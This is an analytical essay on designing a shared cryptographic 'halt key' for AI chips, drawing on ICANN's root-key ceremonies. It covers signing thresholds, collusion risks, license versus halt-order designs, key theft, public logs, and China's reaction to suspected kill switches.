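ICANN has divided the use of the root key since 2010 and kept signing through a broken safe and a pandemic. An argument for giving a halt key to a similar group of seven needs five premises:

1. The holders fail independently of one another.
2. They can tell what they are authorizing.
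3. They can schedule their signing in advance.
4. The signed act is narrow, and the public can check it.
5. The operator that keeps the hardware will carry out a valid decision.

These premises hold fairly well for the root key, although all its hardware is under one country's jurisdiction. They hold less well for a halt key, and how much that matters depends on whether the chips run until they receive a halt order or need a license to run.

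### One threshold, two effects

If three of seven key holders must approve a halt order, any three can stop the chips, and blocking a halt takes five refusals. If the chips instead run on licenses that expire, and three of the seven must approve each renewal, any three can keep the chips running, and stopping them takes five refusals.

| Design and threshold | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running |
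|---|---|---|
| Halt order, three of seven | Any 3 who sign | Any 5 who refuse |
| Halt order, five of seven | Any 5 who sign | Any 3 who refuse |
| Expiring license, three of seven | Any 5 who refuse | Any 3 who sign |
| Expiring license, five of seven | Any 3 who refuse | Any 5 who sign |

With seven keyholders, a license that needs three signatures divides power in the same way as a halt order that needs five, because five holders must refuse to sign to block the license. In general, with n keyholders, a license threshold of k matches a halt order threshold of n − k + 1. A treaty that called only for "five of seven" could make a halt hard or easy, depending on whether its members bought chips that stop on a halt order or chips that stop without a license.

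Five of seven holders can stop the chips either by refusing to sign a three-of-seven license or by signing a five-of-seven halt order. The two schemes differ when holders can't be reached. If five are unreachable, the license lapses and the chips stop. Under the halt-order scheme, the chips keep running because the two remaining holders are too few to issue the order.

### What a higher threshold costs

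Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, as in ICANN's calculation, and an 80 percent chance of being reachable and willing to sign when asked. The second number is only an illustration. Misuse becomes possible when at least k holders are dishonest, and signing fails when fewer than k are available. For three of seven, signing fails if none, one or two holders are available:

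0.2^7 + 7 × 0.8 × 0.2^6 + 21 × 0.8^2 × 0.2^5 ≈ 0.0047,

or about 0.5 percent. The other figures come from the same method.

| Threshold | Enough dishonest holders to misuse the key | Too few available holders to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 of 15 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |

Requiring five custodians to sign instead of three makes misuse about 600 times less likely but a failed signing about 30 times more likely. With five required, a halt order would fail in roughly one real emergency in seven, and the chips would keep running.

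With licenses, a failed signing stops chips that nobody meant to stop, and the holders face that risk every time they sign. With one attempt each quarter, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be about 2 percent if signing required three of the seven holders, and about 47 percent if it required five. When five are required, a second attempt would cut the risk per quarter from 15 percent to about 2 percent, provided that the reasons for the first absences had passed.

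In the last row of the table, a group of 15 with a threshold of seven does better on both counts than any of the groups of seven. This advantage depends entirely on the holders' independence.

### When three holders answer to one government

Now suppose three of the seven holders work for the same government and always act together. As a group, they have a 5 percent chance of being dishonest and an 80 percent chance of being available. The other four remain independent.

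| Threshold | Misuse possible | Signing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.9% | 12% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.07% | 22% |

If three of seven keyholders must sign, misuse is 13 times as likely as before, because that government can sign alone. It could stop every chip that obeys halt orders, or license every chip that needs a license. If five of seven must sign, it can't sign alone, but it could still block any halt order, or stop all the licensed chips by refusing to renew their licenses.

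If three of the seven holders act together, only a threshold of four prevents them from either signing or blocking a signature by themselves. In general, a bloc of b out of n holders can do neither if the threshold is greater than b and no greater than n − b. If four of the seven acted together, they could sign, block, or do both at any threshold.

The larger group loses its advantage in the same way. If the 15 holders include three from each of five governments, they behave like five holders. Seven signatures then require three governments. The chance of misuse rises from 0.0004 percent to 0.12 percent, and the chance of a failed signing rises from 0.08 percent to 5.8 percent.

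An early plan for the root key shows how easily this can happen. VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) would have split control of the key among the 12 organizations that run the root servers. The proposal counted the three organizations based outside the United States as international representation. If signing had required any number from four to nine of the 12, the nine American organizations could have signed without the other three and stopped those three from signing on their own.

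IANA's current policy requires crypto officers to come from separate organizations but sets no similar test for governments. A halt key would need such a test, but nationality alone would be a poor measure, since two allied governments might give their key holders the same instructions.

Holders can also all make the same honest mistake. BTW Media, a technology news site, points out that seven cardholders who rely on one faulty script don't provide seven independent judgments. The holders of a halt key might all depend on one intelligence agency's account of an AI system that only its developer had examined. If that account were wrong, all seven could sign in good faith, a possibility the binomial calculation leaves out.

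### Knowing what to sign

A crypto officer checks whether two hashes match, which requires no opinion about the internet. The holder of a halt key would have to judge whether a danger justified stopping the chips, or at least whether someone else had properly decided that it did. *Resourced Authority* leaves this judgment to people, because a chip can count computations and enforce a limit but can't determine whether anyone has come to harm.

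The holders could check only procedure, signing once they had confirmed that the halt authority had voted and that the order named the right chips. This would be quick and wouldn't require access to secrets, but it would give no protection if the authority were mistaken or under pressure.

If the key holders judged the danger for themselves, they would be a second halt authority with a veto over the first. They would also need evidence that a government or company might refuse to share. A holder who couldn't see the evidence would have to either trust the first authority or block it.

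In an early debate about the DNSSEC root key, *Securing The Root* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2007) proposed several signers for the root zone. When the Internet Governance Project presented the plan online under the same title (2007), one reader objected that the signers would have little choice but to sign blindly whatever they received. Another reader, Thierry Moreau, answered that a signer could refuse and sign an edited version instead. He also doubted that anyone could call such a signer "rogue", since there would be no higher authority to decide which version was right.

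BTW Media suggests dividing judgment separately from the ability to act. Several people would hold credentials, and at least one person could challenge the decision itself. That person would have access to the evidence, enough competence to find errors, and protection from retaliation. For halt orders, this seems better than asking every credential holder to judge the decision. The challenger could question the evidence before the halt authority voted. The holders could then quickly check the result of the vote, and they could still refuse an order the authority had not voted for.

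Even a procedural check can fail if the holders see a false version of the order. A compromised computer could display a two-day halt of one data center while sending the HSM an order to stop every chip. Each halt key holder would need a separate device that decodes the order and shows its actual terms.

### Signing on short notice

IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a key ceremony with at least 30 days' notice. Even an emergency ceremony allows the volunteers two or three days to travel. A halt order might be useful only if the holders could sign it within hours, in which case they wouldn't have time to gather in one place.

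The custodians could instead keep their own signing keys and sign wherever they are. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses this approach for software installed on robots. The robot's software collects separate signatures and accepts a package only if at least k trusted publishers have signed it. Alternatively, the signers could use a threshold scheme such as FROST, exchanging messages to produce one short joint signature. Either way, an attacker has to compromise at least k signers.

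If the holders sign a halt order separately, they can do so at different times without a live connection to one another, and everyone can see who signed. However, the chip has to contain every holder's public key. If the designer hardwired those keys, as Petrie recommends, nobody could replace a holder who died or defected. With a joint signature, the chip needs only one public key, and the holders can create new shares for their successors without changing that key. But former holders who kept enough of the old shares could still sign.

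Remote signing can also make coercion harder to notice. Other people at a ceremony can see if a crypto officer looks frightened, but a key holder signing at home under threat may have no witnesses.

The holders could also sign halt orders in advance and lock them away. This would make a halt very fast, but the threshold would apply only at signing, so whoever had a signed order could stop the chips without asking the holders again. If the holders used such orders at all, the orders would have to expire soon and cover few chips.

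### What it costs to issue licenses ahead

Licenses fit a schedule much better, since the holders know when the current ones will run out. But issuing licenses in advance delays any later halt. If the holders meet once a quarter and issue every chip a three-month license at the meeting, the chips can run for three months even if the holders learn of a reason to halt them the next day. If the chips renew on different days, spread evenly over the quarter, half of them will still be running six and a half weeks after a decision to halt.

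Copying ICANN's timetable would make the delay longer. ICANN signs at least 33 days before a quarter begins. If the holders of a halt key signed licenses that early and delivered them at once, chips could run for about four months after the meeting.

A chip that stores several short licenses can run for as long as a chip with one long license. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes Petrie's earlier firmware design, in which each license has its own number and works once. A chip would ideally store several so that a late delivery didn't interrupt its work. With thirteen weekly licenses, it could run for three months.

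The nonces in Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, prevent this kind of stockpiling. The authorizer could still grant three months of work in a single license, but a power failure would erase whatever remained. Operators would want frequent licenses if they were worried about power cuts, but large ones if they were worried about absent signers.

ICANN partly avoids the problem for the root because Verisign publishes ICANN's signatures one slot at a time. For chips that accept licenses signed in advance, the holders could likewise sign 13 weekly licenses and have an operator deliver one each Monday. A halt would then take effect within a week. But the operator could stop every chip by withholding the next license, without consulting any holder. It could also keep delivering licenses after the holders had decided on a halt. Requiring a quorum of holders for each delivery would restore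 their control, but they would have to act every week, which advance signing was meant to avoid.

A better compromise may be to use different thresholds for starting and stopping the licensing machines. For example, five of seven holders could authorize the machines for three months, and any four could order them to stop. This would keep licenses short and let the holders intervene between meetings. It would work only if the machines' operator obeyed the holders.

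### A narrow message with broad effects

The root key signs little besides a list of keys, and a designer could limit halt orders similarly. A chip might accept only orders that name a batch of chips and end within 14 days, so a mistaken halt would expire unless the key holders renewed it.

The effects would be much harder to limit. *Resourced Authority* notes that a license can set limits only in units the hardware can count, such as operations, running time or tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), so it can't forbid dangerous research and permit everything else. If a hospital's software and a dangerous training run used chips from the same batch, the same order would stop both.

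The public could verify the signatures on a halt order but not necessarily the reason for it. In the plan by Kuerbis and Mueller, each signer would have returned a signed copy of the same root zone. If a signer had altered an entry, the change would have been detectable because that copy would have differed from the others. Comparing copies could not verify a claim that an AI system is about to cause a disaster. The evidence might also need to stay secret, for instance if it explained how to make a weapon.

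Withheld licenses would be even harder to check than signed halt orders, because a missing license carries no signature. Outsiders couldn't tell a deliberate halt from a broken connection or an absent holder. A rule could require any holder who refuses to sign a license to publish a signed statement of refusal, which would at least distinguish refusal from a failure to respond.

### If the operator disobeys

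ICANN's crypto officers can't use the root key without ICANN, which controls the building and the guard keys to their boxes. VeriSign would have had similar power under its 2008 plan. It offered to store the key for the 12 root server organizations and argued that this would give it no special control. VeriSign couldn't have made signatures without the organizations' credentials, but it could have stopped the organizations from signing by denying them access to the key.

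IANA's staff depend less on the officers than the officers depend on them. If officers are unavailable and the root's signatures are about to expire, IANA's disaster procedure allows staff to drill open the boxes on camera and then sign. If neither facility is accessible, staff may create a temporary key in another HSM elsewhere and publish it as a new trust anchor. This makes sense for the root, because nearly everyone wants the DNS to keep working.

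The same procedure would defeat a halt key based on licenses. Five of seven holders might refuse to renew the licenses because they believed the chips were dangerous. An operator that disagreed, or whose government did, could declare the holders unavailable, drill open the boxes and issue the licenses. If the key signed halt orders instead, the operator's staff could use the same bypass to stop chips that the holders wanted to keep running.

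A halt key's rules would therefore have to treat holders' refusal as a decision, not a fault to repair. Removing the bypass would be dangerous too, since an accident that killed or isolated enough holders could leave licensed chips off permanently. Appointing reserve holders in advance, under the same rules as the originals, would be safer than giving the operator an exception.

If each holder kept a separate key, the holders could issue halt orders largely without an operator. Once enough of them had signed, the order would be an ordinary file that anyone could send to the chips, though a chip's owner could still block it. Licensing needs machines that run all day, so it leaves more power with whoever runs them and with the courts of the country where they are. Under licensing, an operator could halt the chips as effectively as the holders could, just by stopping work.

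### Volunteers, officials or both

ICANN's *Launch TCR Selection* excluded people affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Commerce Department from the first group of root key volunteers in 2010. Sigstore, a project that helps programmers sign open-source software, describes a similar choice in *A New Kind of Trust Root*. It picked five key holders from its own community for their expertise, and they came from different backgrounds, industries and companies.

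Volunteers like these could help guard a halt key against a dishonest operator, because they know the technology and don't take orders from a ministry. But VeriSign's criteria for the root's key holders included neutrality, meaning no stake in what the root contained, and few AI experts could meet that standard for AI chips. Many work for companies that own the chips or compete with those that do. Volunteers would also be easy to threaten, since they have no guards or diplomatic immunity. And a government might reasonably object to a foreign engineer being able to stop its tax office's computers.

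Officials appointed by states would have a clearer mandate. Their governments could protect them and keep a duty officer available at all hours, which should raise the 80 percent chance of finding a willing signer. But officials follow their governments' instructions, so each government's appointees should count as one holder, however many seats they occupy. A government could also recall its appointee during an unrelated dispute. If the chips needed licenses to run and the signing threshold were high, a few recalls could stop all the chips.

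A mixed group could have two thresholds, so that a signature needed, for example, three of five state appointees and two of four independent experts. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability of misuse would be about 0.0016 percent, and signing would fail about 8 percent of the time. With a single threshold of five from the same nine people, the probability of misuse would be 0.0033 percent and signing would fail 2 percent of the time. If all nine acted independently, the mixed rule would therefore be a poor tradeoff, because it would halve an already small risk of misuse but make signing four times as likely to fail.

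The mixed rule helps when the keyholders don't act independently. If any five of the nine could sign, the five governments could do so without any of the experts. Under the mixed rule, signing would take at least three governments and two experts. This is probably worth the extra failures for halt orders, where governments acting together could otherwise stop everyone else's chips. For licenses, the same rule would let three experts stop every chip by refusing to sign, and governments seem unlikely to grant them that power.

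The rules should state from the start how long key holders serve, whoever they are. Lamb (2010), in *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management*, told network operators that the DNSSEC root key's volunteers would serve for a year at a time if the first ceremony went well, but four of them are still serving.

### One country or several

Keeping both signing sites in one country, as ICANN does, makes it easier to move equipment and staff between them and means that only one government's courts can interfere. That might be acceptable for a halt key that covered only American chips.

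Moving one site abroad would prevent any single government from closing every site. But if each site could sign alone, as ICANN's can, the move would also let a second government seize a working copy of the key. Either host government could then stop the chips if the key signed halt orders. If the key instead signed licenses, either could keep the chips running after the other countries had agreed to a halt.

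Three sites in three countries could avoid this if each had its own signing key and a chip accepted an order or a license only with signatures from two of them. No host government acting alone could then issue or block either one. The sites wouldn't need a connection to each other, since each could add its signature to the same file. But each would need its own staff and credential holders, and two sites would have to be ready whenever the chips needed a signature. The choice of hosts would matter more than the number, because two close allies could sign without the third and block anything it wanted to sign.

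## Could a halt authority be distrusted?

Dividing a halt key makes misuse less likely, but a thief, a court or a dishonest majority of holders could still produce valid signatures. When a certificate authority (CA) failed, browser makers stopped accepting its signatures. Doing the same to a halt authority would mean removing its public key from the chips. Distrust worked on the web because outsiders could detect misuse, browser makers could change their software quickly, websites could switch to other CAs, and the web stayed secure without the failed CA.

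### Four conditions, tested on chips

Misuse of a CA's key left a false certificate that a browser or a public log could expose. A false halt order is even easier to notice, because chips stop, but by then the harm has happened. Misuse of a licensing key is much harder to notice, because chips that should be off keep running, perhaps in a data center nobody has found.

Errors of judgment are harder to prove in either design. Browser makers could compare a CA's conduct with written rules. But if a halt authority stops chips because it fears an AI system and no disaster follows, outsiders can't easily tell whether the halt prevented a disaster or was a false alarm.

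Browser makers could remove a CA with an update in days, but nobody can remove a public key hardwired into a chip. A thief who stole the matching private key could use it for as long as the chips last. Petrie recommends a separate key for each batch of chips. If a million chips came in ten equal batches, the theft of one key would then affect only 100,000 of them.

The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose is more flexible, because its compulsory updates could replace a key, and their operators could shorten the interval between updates when necessary. Chips could do better than browsers here, because an outdated chip would stop working instead of continuing to trust a failed authority.

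A designer could also hardwire several public keys and give each one a fuse that permanently disables it. Petrie considers similar one-time memory for counting licenses, but notes that writing to it requires an external high-voltage source, which someone might disable. An owner buying licenses from a thief would have a good reason to disable that source, but an owner whose chip obeys halt orders would let the fuse burn, because the chip would then stop obeying that key.

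Websites could choose among hundreds of CAs, but chips would probably have only one or a few halt authorities. Having more would also be a problem, because owners would choose the most lenient license issuer.

Chips fail the last condition most clearly. A website that switches CAs is as secure as before, and its visitors want their browsers to reject impostors. A chip's owner may want to escape the check, because it lets someone else stop the chip. The web also stays protected when one CA is removed, whereas no one could order a halt if the only halt authority were removed.

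### Who controls the accepted keys

Suppose a data center operator in Frankfurt can delete the halt key from its own chips. It could respond to a theft of the key within minutes, but it could also evade a justified halt order by deleting the key before the order reached the chips. Giving this power to the German government instead would prevent the operator from evading an order on its own, but the government might want to protect its companies or its army from the order.

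If only the chip maker can change the key, neither the operator nor the government can refuse a halt by changing it. But the maker then becomes the final custodian, whatever the signing threshold. Even if five of seven holders from seven countries had to agree on a halt order, a few employees with the company's firmware key could install a different public key and make the holders irrelevant.

The maker is also subject to its own government. In *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) worries that export rules could oblige a manufacturer to switch off chips in another country's defense systems. Nvidia's new tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies is a milder example of a maker carrying its government's policy abroad. According to TechRadar, the tracking software will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces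 export controls.

| Who can change the accepted key | After a theft | After a justified halt order |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The stolen key keeps working | Nobody can escape by deleting the key |
| The data center operator | Can protect its own chips at once | Can refuse the halt |
| The operator's government | Can protect chips in its territory | Can refuse the halt there |
| The chip maker | Can protect all its chips | Can cancel the halt everywhere |
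| A council of states | Can protect all chips once enough members agree | Can cancel the halt if enough members agree |

A council separate from the people who sign halts could control key changes. Suppose it has ten member states, any seven of which can replace the halt key, and each replacement takes effect after 30 days. Three states hosting halted chips couldn't remove the key by themselves, and neither could the chip maker if the chips required the council's signatures for any key change. The delay would give outsiders time to notice a secret or coerced change, and would prevent even seven states from responding to a halt order by removing the key the next day.

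However, a thief would also have those 30 days, and four members who benefited from a misused key could keep it in place by refusing to vote for its removal. The council might adopt a faster procedure for suspending a key. But suspending the only halt-order key is a way to refuse a halt, so a low threshold for suspension would defeat the purpose of a high threshold for replacement.

The council would have its own signing keys, which someone could steal or misuse. A second council could control those keys, but the chain must eventually end in a key that nobody can change or a company that can change it. The chip maker also writes the firmware that checks the council's signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest helping rival states trust a design by sharing its source code and documents, reviewing each decision with the other side's experts, and taking sample components apart. These measures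 could expose a hidden way around the council, but they couldn't make the company require the council's signatures in its next chip.

### A stolen key in both kinds of chip

On a Monday, a halt authority's auditors find a broken seal on an HSM and can't rule out that someone has copied the key. A million chips accept signatures made with that key. Each chip's owner must install an update at least every 90 days. If the chips need licenses, each license lasts a week, and renewals are spread evenly across the week.

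With licensed chips, the thief can't stop any chips but can license ones that should be off. The authority's first option is to issue an update that removes the key immediately, as browser makers did with DigiNotar's. If every owner installs the update on Monday, half the chips stop by Thursday night and the rest by the following Monday, because none of them can renew their licenses. The update therefore causes a worldwide halt, which the thief could not have done. Owners who expect this will probably postpone the update as long as they can, so the chips of those who comply promptly will stop first.

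To avoid this, the chips must already accept a second issuer. The authority could then remove the stolen key as soon as the second issuer was ready to take over renewals.

A staged removal like Symantec's is gentler because no chip has to stop. The first update adds a second issuer, owners move to it, and a later update removes the old key. Until then, the thief's licenses may work for months. That delay may be tolerable in ordinary times, when most chips are allowed to run anyway, but it defeats any halt the authority is trying to enforce. The authority couldn't just announce a cutoff date, as browsers did for Entrust, because a chip that counts operations instead of days may not track the date.

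A thief who has the halt key can immediately stop every chip that obeys it, so owners will quickly install an update that removes the key. But if that was the only key, nobody can halt the chips until they accept a new one, and owners have little reason to hurry to install it. The update that removes the old key should therefore also install the new one. ICANN allows itself 48 hours to create and publish an interim root key. A halt authority would need a replacement ready in advance to act faster.

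During a staged removal, these chips would accept both keys, and the thief could keep stopping them. The serial numbers that prevent reuse of old halt orders could make matters worse. If a chip obeys only orders with a higher number than the last, the thief can send one with the highest possible number, and the chip will ignore every later order signed with that key, including an order to restart. The replacement key would therefore need its own numbering.

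| Chip design | Immediate removal | Staged removal |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses, one issuer | All chips stop within a week of the update | Impossible until the chips accept a second issuer |
| Licenses, second issuer ready | Chips renew with the second issuer | Chips keep running, but the thief's licenses work for months |
| Halt orders, one key | The thief loses control, but nobody can order a halt | Impossible until the chips accept a second key |
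| Halt orders, second key ready | The authority regains sole control | Both the authority and the thief can stop chips for months |

In this example the auditors only suspect a theft. A saboteur could break the seal without copying anything, hoping the authority would panic and remove its own key. Removing the key would stop every chip in a system that uses licenses from a single issuer, while in a system that uses halt orders it would disable the off-switch just before the saboteur needed it disabled. If a replacement key is ready, the authority can change keys on suspicion alone, and a false alarm does little harm beyond the work of switching.

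### The cost of a second license issuer

The simplest arrangement would let chips accept a license from either issuer at any time. The chips would keep running after the loss of one issuer, but a halt would require both issuers to refuse licenses. If one issuer were in the United States and the other in China, each could keep its own country's chips running through a halt that the other wanted.

A dormant second issuer would avoid this. Its public key would be in every chip from the start, but the chips would accept its licenses only after the council signed an activation message. Owners would make sure the message arrived, because their chips would otherwise stop. Some licenses would expire within hours, so the council couldn't take 30 days to send the message. Activation would need a much faster procedure than adding a new key.

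The council's power to activate the second issuer would also let it overrule a halt. If the first issuer stopped renewing licenses because it had found a real danger, the council could declare that the issuer had failed and activate the second. This would give owners an appeal against a mistaken or malicious halt, but it would also let governments escape a justified one.

The second issuer would need enough capacity for the full load, about 23,000 signatures a second in Petrie's example, and an up-to-date list of the chips that should stay off. It should also use separate networks and equipment, because the intruder at DigiNotar reached all of the company's CA servers through one shared system. Regular practice, such as licensing 1 percent of the chips every month, would show whether the second issuer could take over.

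Petrie's security blocks with shared secrets complicate the handover, because a second issuer would need copies of the secrets, and thieves could then steal them from either issuer. But these blocks could also help after a theft of the signing key, if a different organization held the shared secrets. A thief with only the signing key could unlock only some of a chip's blocks, and the chip's computations would still fail. The second organization could therefore stop the thief even though the public key is hardwired. However, either organization could also stop every chip by refusing to cooperate.

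### A public log of halts and licenses

A chip could reject any halt order or license that lacked a receipt from a public log, as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. If receipts from any two of five log operators were enough, three logs could fail without preventing a halt or a renewal. The chip would also need the log operators' public keys, raising the same questions about who could change them.

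The log would help most with stolen licensing keys. A thief couldn't use one without leaving a public entry, unless two log operators helped to hide it. The real issuer could compare the entries with its own records and find any license it hadn't signed. For halt orders, the log would show who had signed, which chips the order named and when it would end. It would also expose an authority that described one order to the public and sent the chips a different one.

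There would be few halt orders, but Petrie's example requires two billion licenses a day. Log operators could combine a day's licenses in a tree of hashes like the ones used for certificates. A tree that size has 31 levels, so proving that it contains a particular license takes 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte at the usual hash length. To check the proof, the security blocks would need extra circuitry or would have to rely on another part of the chip that an attacker might tamper with.

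States may also want proof that an issuer has not licensed a chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that this would let one state show another that a device is off, even if nobody can inspect it, but that proving a license does not exist is harder than proving that one does. A log sorted by chip number can provide this proof. If the entry for chip 1041 is followed immediately by the entry for 1043, the log contains no license for chip 1042. This shows that the chip is off only if chips reject unlogged licenses and have used up their earlier ones.

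Such a log would reveal how many chips were running and when, and companies and armies would want to hide that. The issuer could replace the chips' ID numbers with codes that only it and the owner understood, but then other states couldn't check whether a particular data center was off.

A log cannot prevent a bad halt, because a chip stops as soon as it receives a valid order with its receipts. It also cannot show that a halt was justified, although the authority could publish its reasons there. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that officials should answer before ordering a shutdown, including where the incident comes from, which effective intervention would be least disruptive, and how to verify that it worked. If the authority recorded its answers at the time, it would be harder for it to invent a justification later.

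Publishing a halt order immediately could be dangerous in an emergency, because an operator who saw its data center in the log might disconnect it before the order arrived. To prevent this, the authority could first log only a hash of the order combined with a secret random number, then publish the order and the number after 72 hours. Without the random number, anyone could hash likely orders and look for a match. A chip would receive the full order and check it against the logged hash.

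Even a sealed entry would warn everyone that a halt was coming somewhere. The authority could hide the timing by logging one sealed entry every hour, nearly all of them blank, and opening each after three days. If some evidence had to stay secret for longer, independent reviewers could examine it in private, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers. With licenses, a halt instead appears in the log as missing renewals, which outsiders will notice if they can read the chip numbers.

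### If a state refuses

China's treatment of Nvidia suggests how a government might react to a foreign halt key. In the summer of 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing to track exported chips, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia for documents about alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and raised the possibility of a backdoor or hidden functions (tportal's *Nvidia odbacila kineske optužbe o 'kill switchu' u AI čipovima*). The tracking then under discussion required neither a kill switch nor a backdoor (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

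Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had a kill switch. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. According to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*, he also recalled the Clipper chip, a 1990s US project to give the government access to encrypted communications, which failed because of serious security flaws.

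Soon after the denial, Beijing directed Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips over security concerns, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia stopped producing the H20, and 700,000 of the chips sat idle.

China remained cautious when the United States allowed sales of a much better chip, the H200, that December. Regulators considered limiting imports based on whether companies also bought Chinese chips (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). Chandy Ye, a lawyer quoted in TV3's *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai*, said Chinese authorities had been steering companies away from the H200 since January 2026. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*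 attributes Beijing's position to reluctance to rely more on American technology.

The refusal was selective. CNA's sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200 chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia product. Later that November, Nvidia itself stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Sales after that therefore no longer show what Beijing would permit.

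These events don't show how much the suspicion of a kill switch mattered by itself, because China also wanted to support its own chip industry and security concerns gave it a convenient reason to do so. The chips had no known off-switch, and Sharma found no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling a customer's chips over an export violation. If suspicion alone contributed to a purchasing ban, an openly acknowledged foreign halt key would probably meet stronger resistance.

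A state that refused the halt key could stockpile older chips that don't have one. Export limits have already created a market for restricted hardware. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200 chips sold in mainland China for more than six million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. Older chips might sell at a similar premium if all new chips had a halt key.

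The state could also build its own chips. Huawei's are still behind Nvidia's but increasingly good enough for many purposes (Tom's Hardware), and Transformer mentions reported plans to triple China's output of AI chips in 2026. The United States could try to slow this through the Match Act, a bill that would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). But Ansari warns that a few manufacturers have less and less time in which they could put controls into most of the world's chips, and that the controls still need years of development.

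Renting computing power abroad would be a less effective way to avoid a halt authority. Some Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, and any halt key in those chips would affect tenants as well as owners.

A state might accept a halt key more readily if it could leave later. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which a device follows a set of rules for a fixed period and even its owner can't cancel them early. A state could accept a halt key on these terms for two years and decide after one whether to renew. It couldn't withdraw during an emergency, and the other states would have a year's warning before it left. This is a better compromise than letting each state delete the key whenever it likes, though a state might easily outlast a halt that began in the final weeks of its commitment.

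Whether a state would stay depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. In Petrie and colleagues' game-theoretic model, an agreement could be stable if leaving gives a state at most a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and winning is less than about one and a half times as good as the existing balance of power. A simple calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If staying is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, then leaving at those thresholds is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01. A state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent gets 0.90 from leaving and should stay, while one that puts it at 2 percent gets 1.10 and should leave.

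The states that worry least about AI would therefore be the most likely to build chips without a halt key. In an emergency, the remaining members would have to decide whether to stop their own chips while those states kept theirs running.
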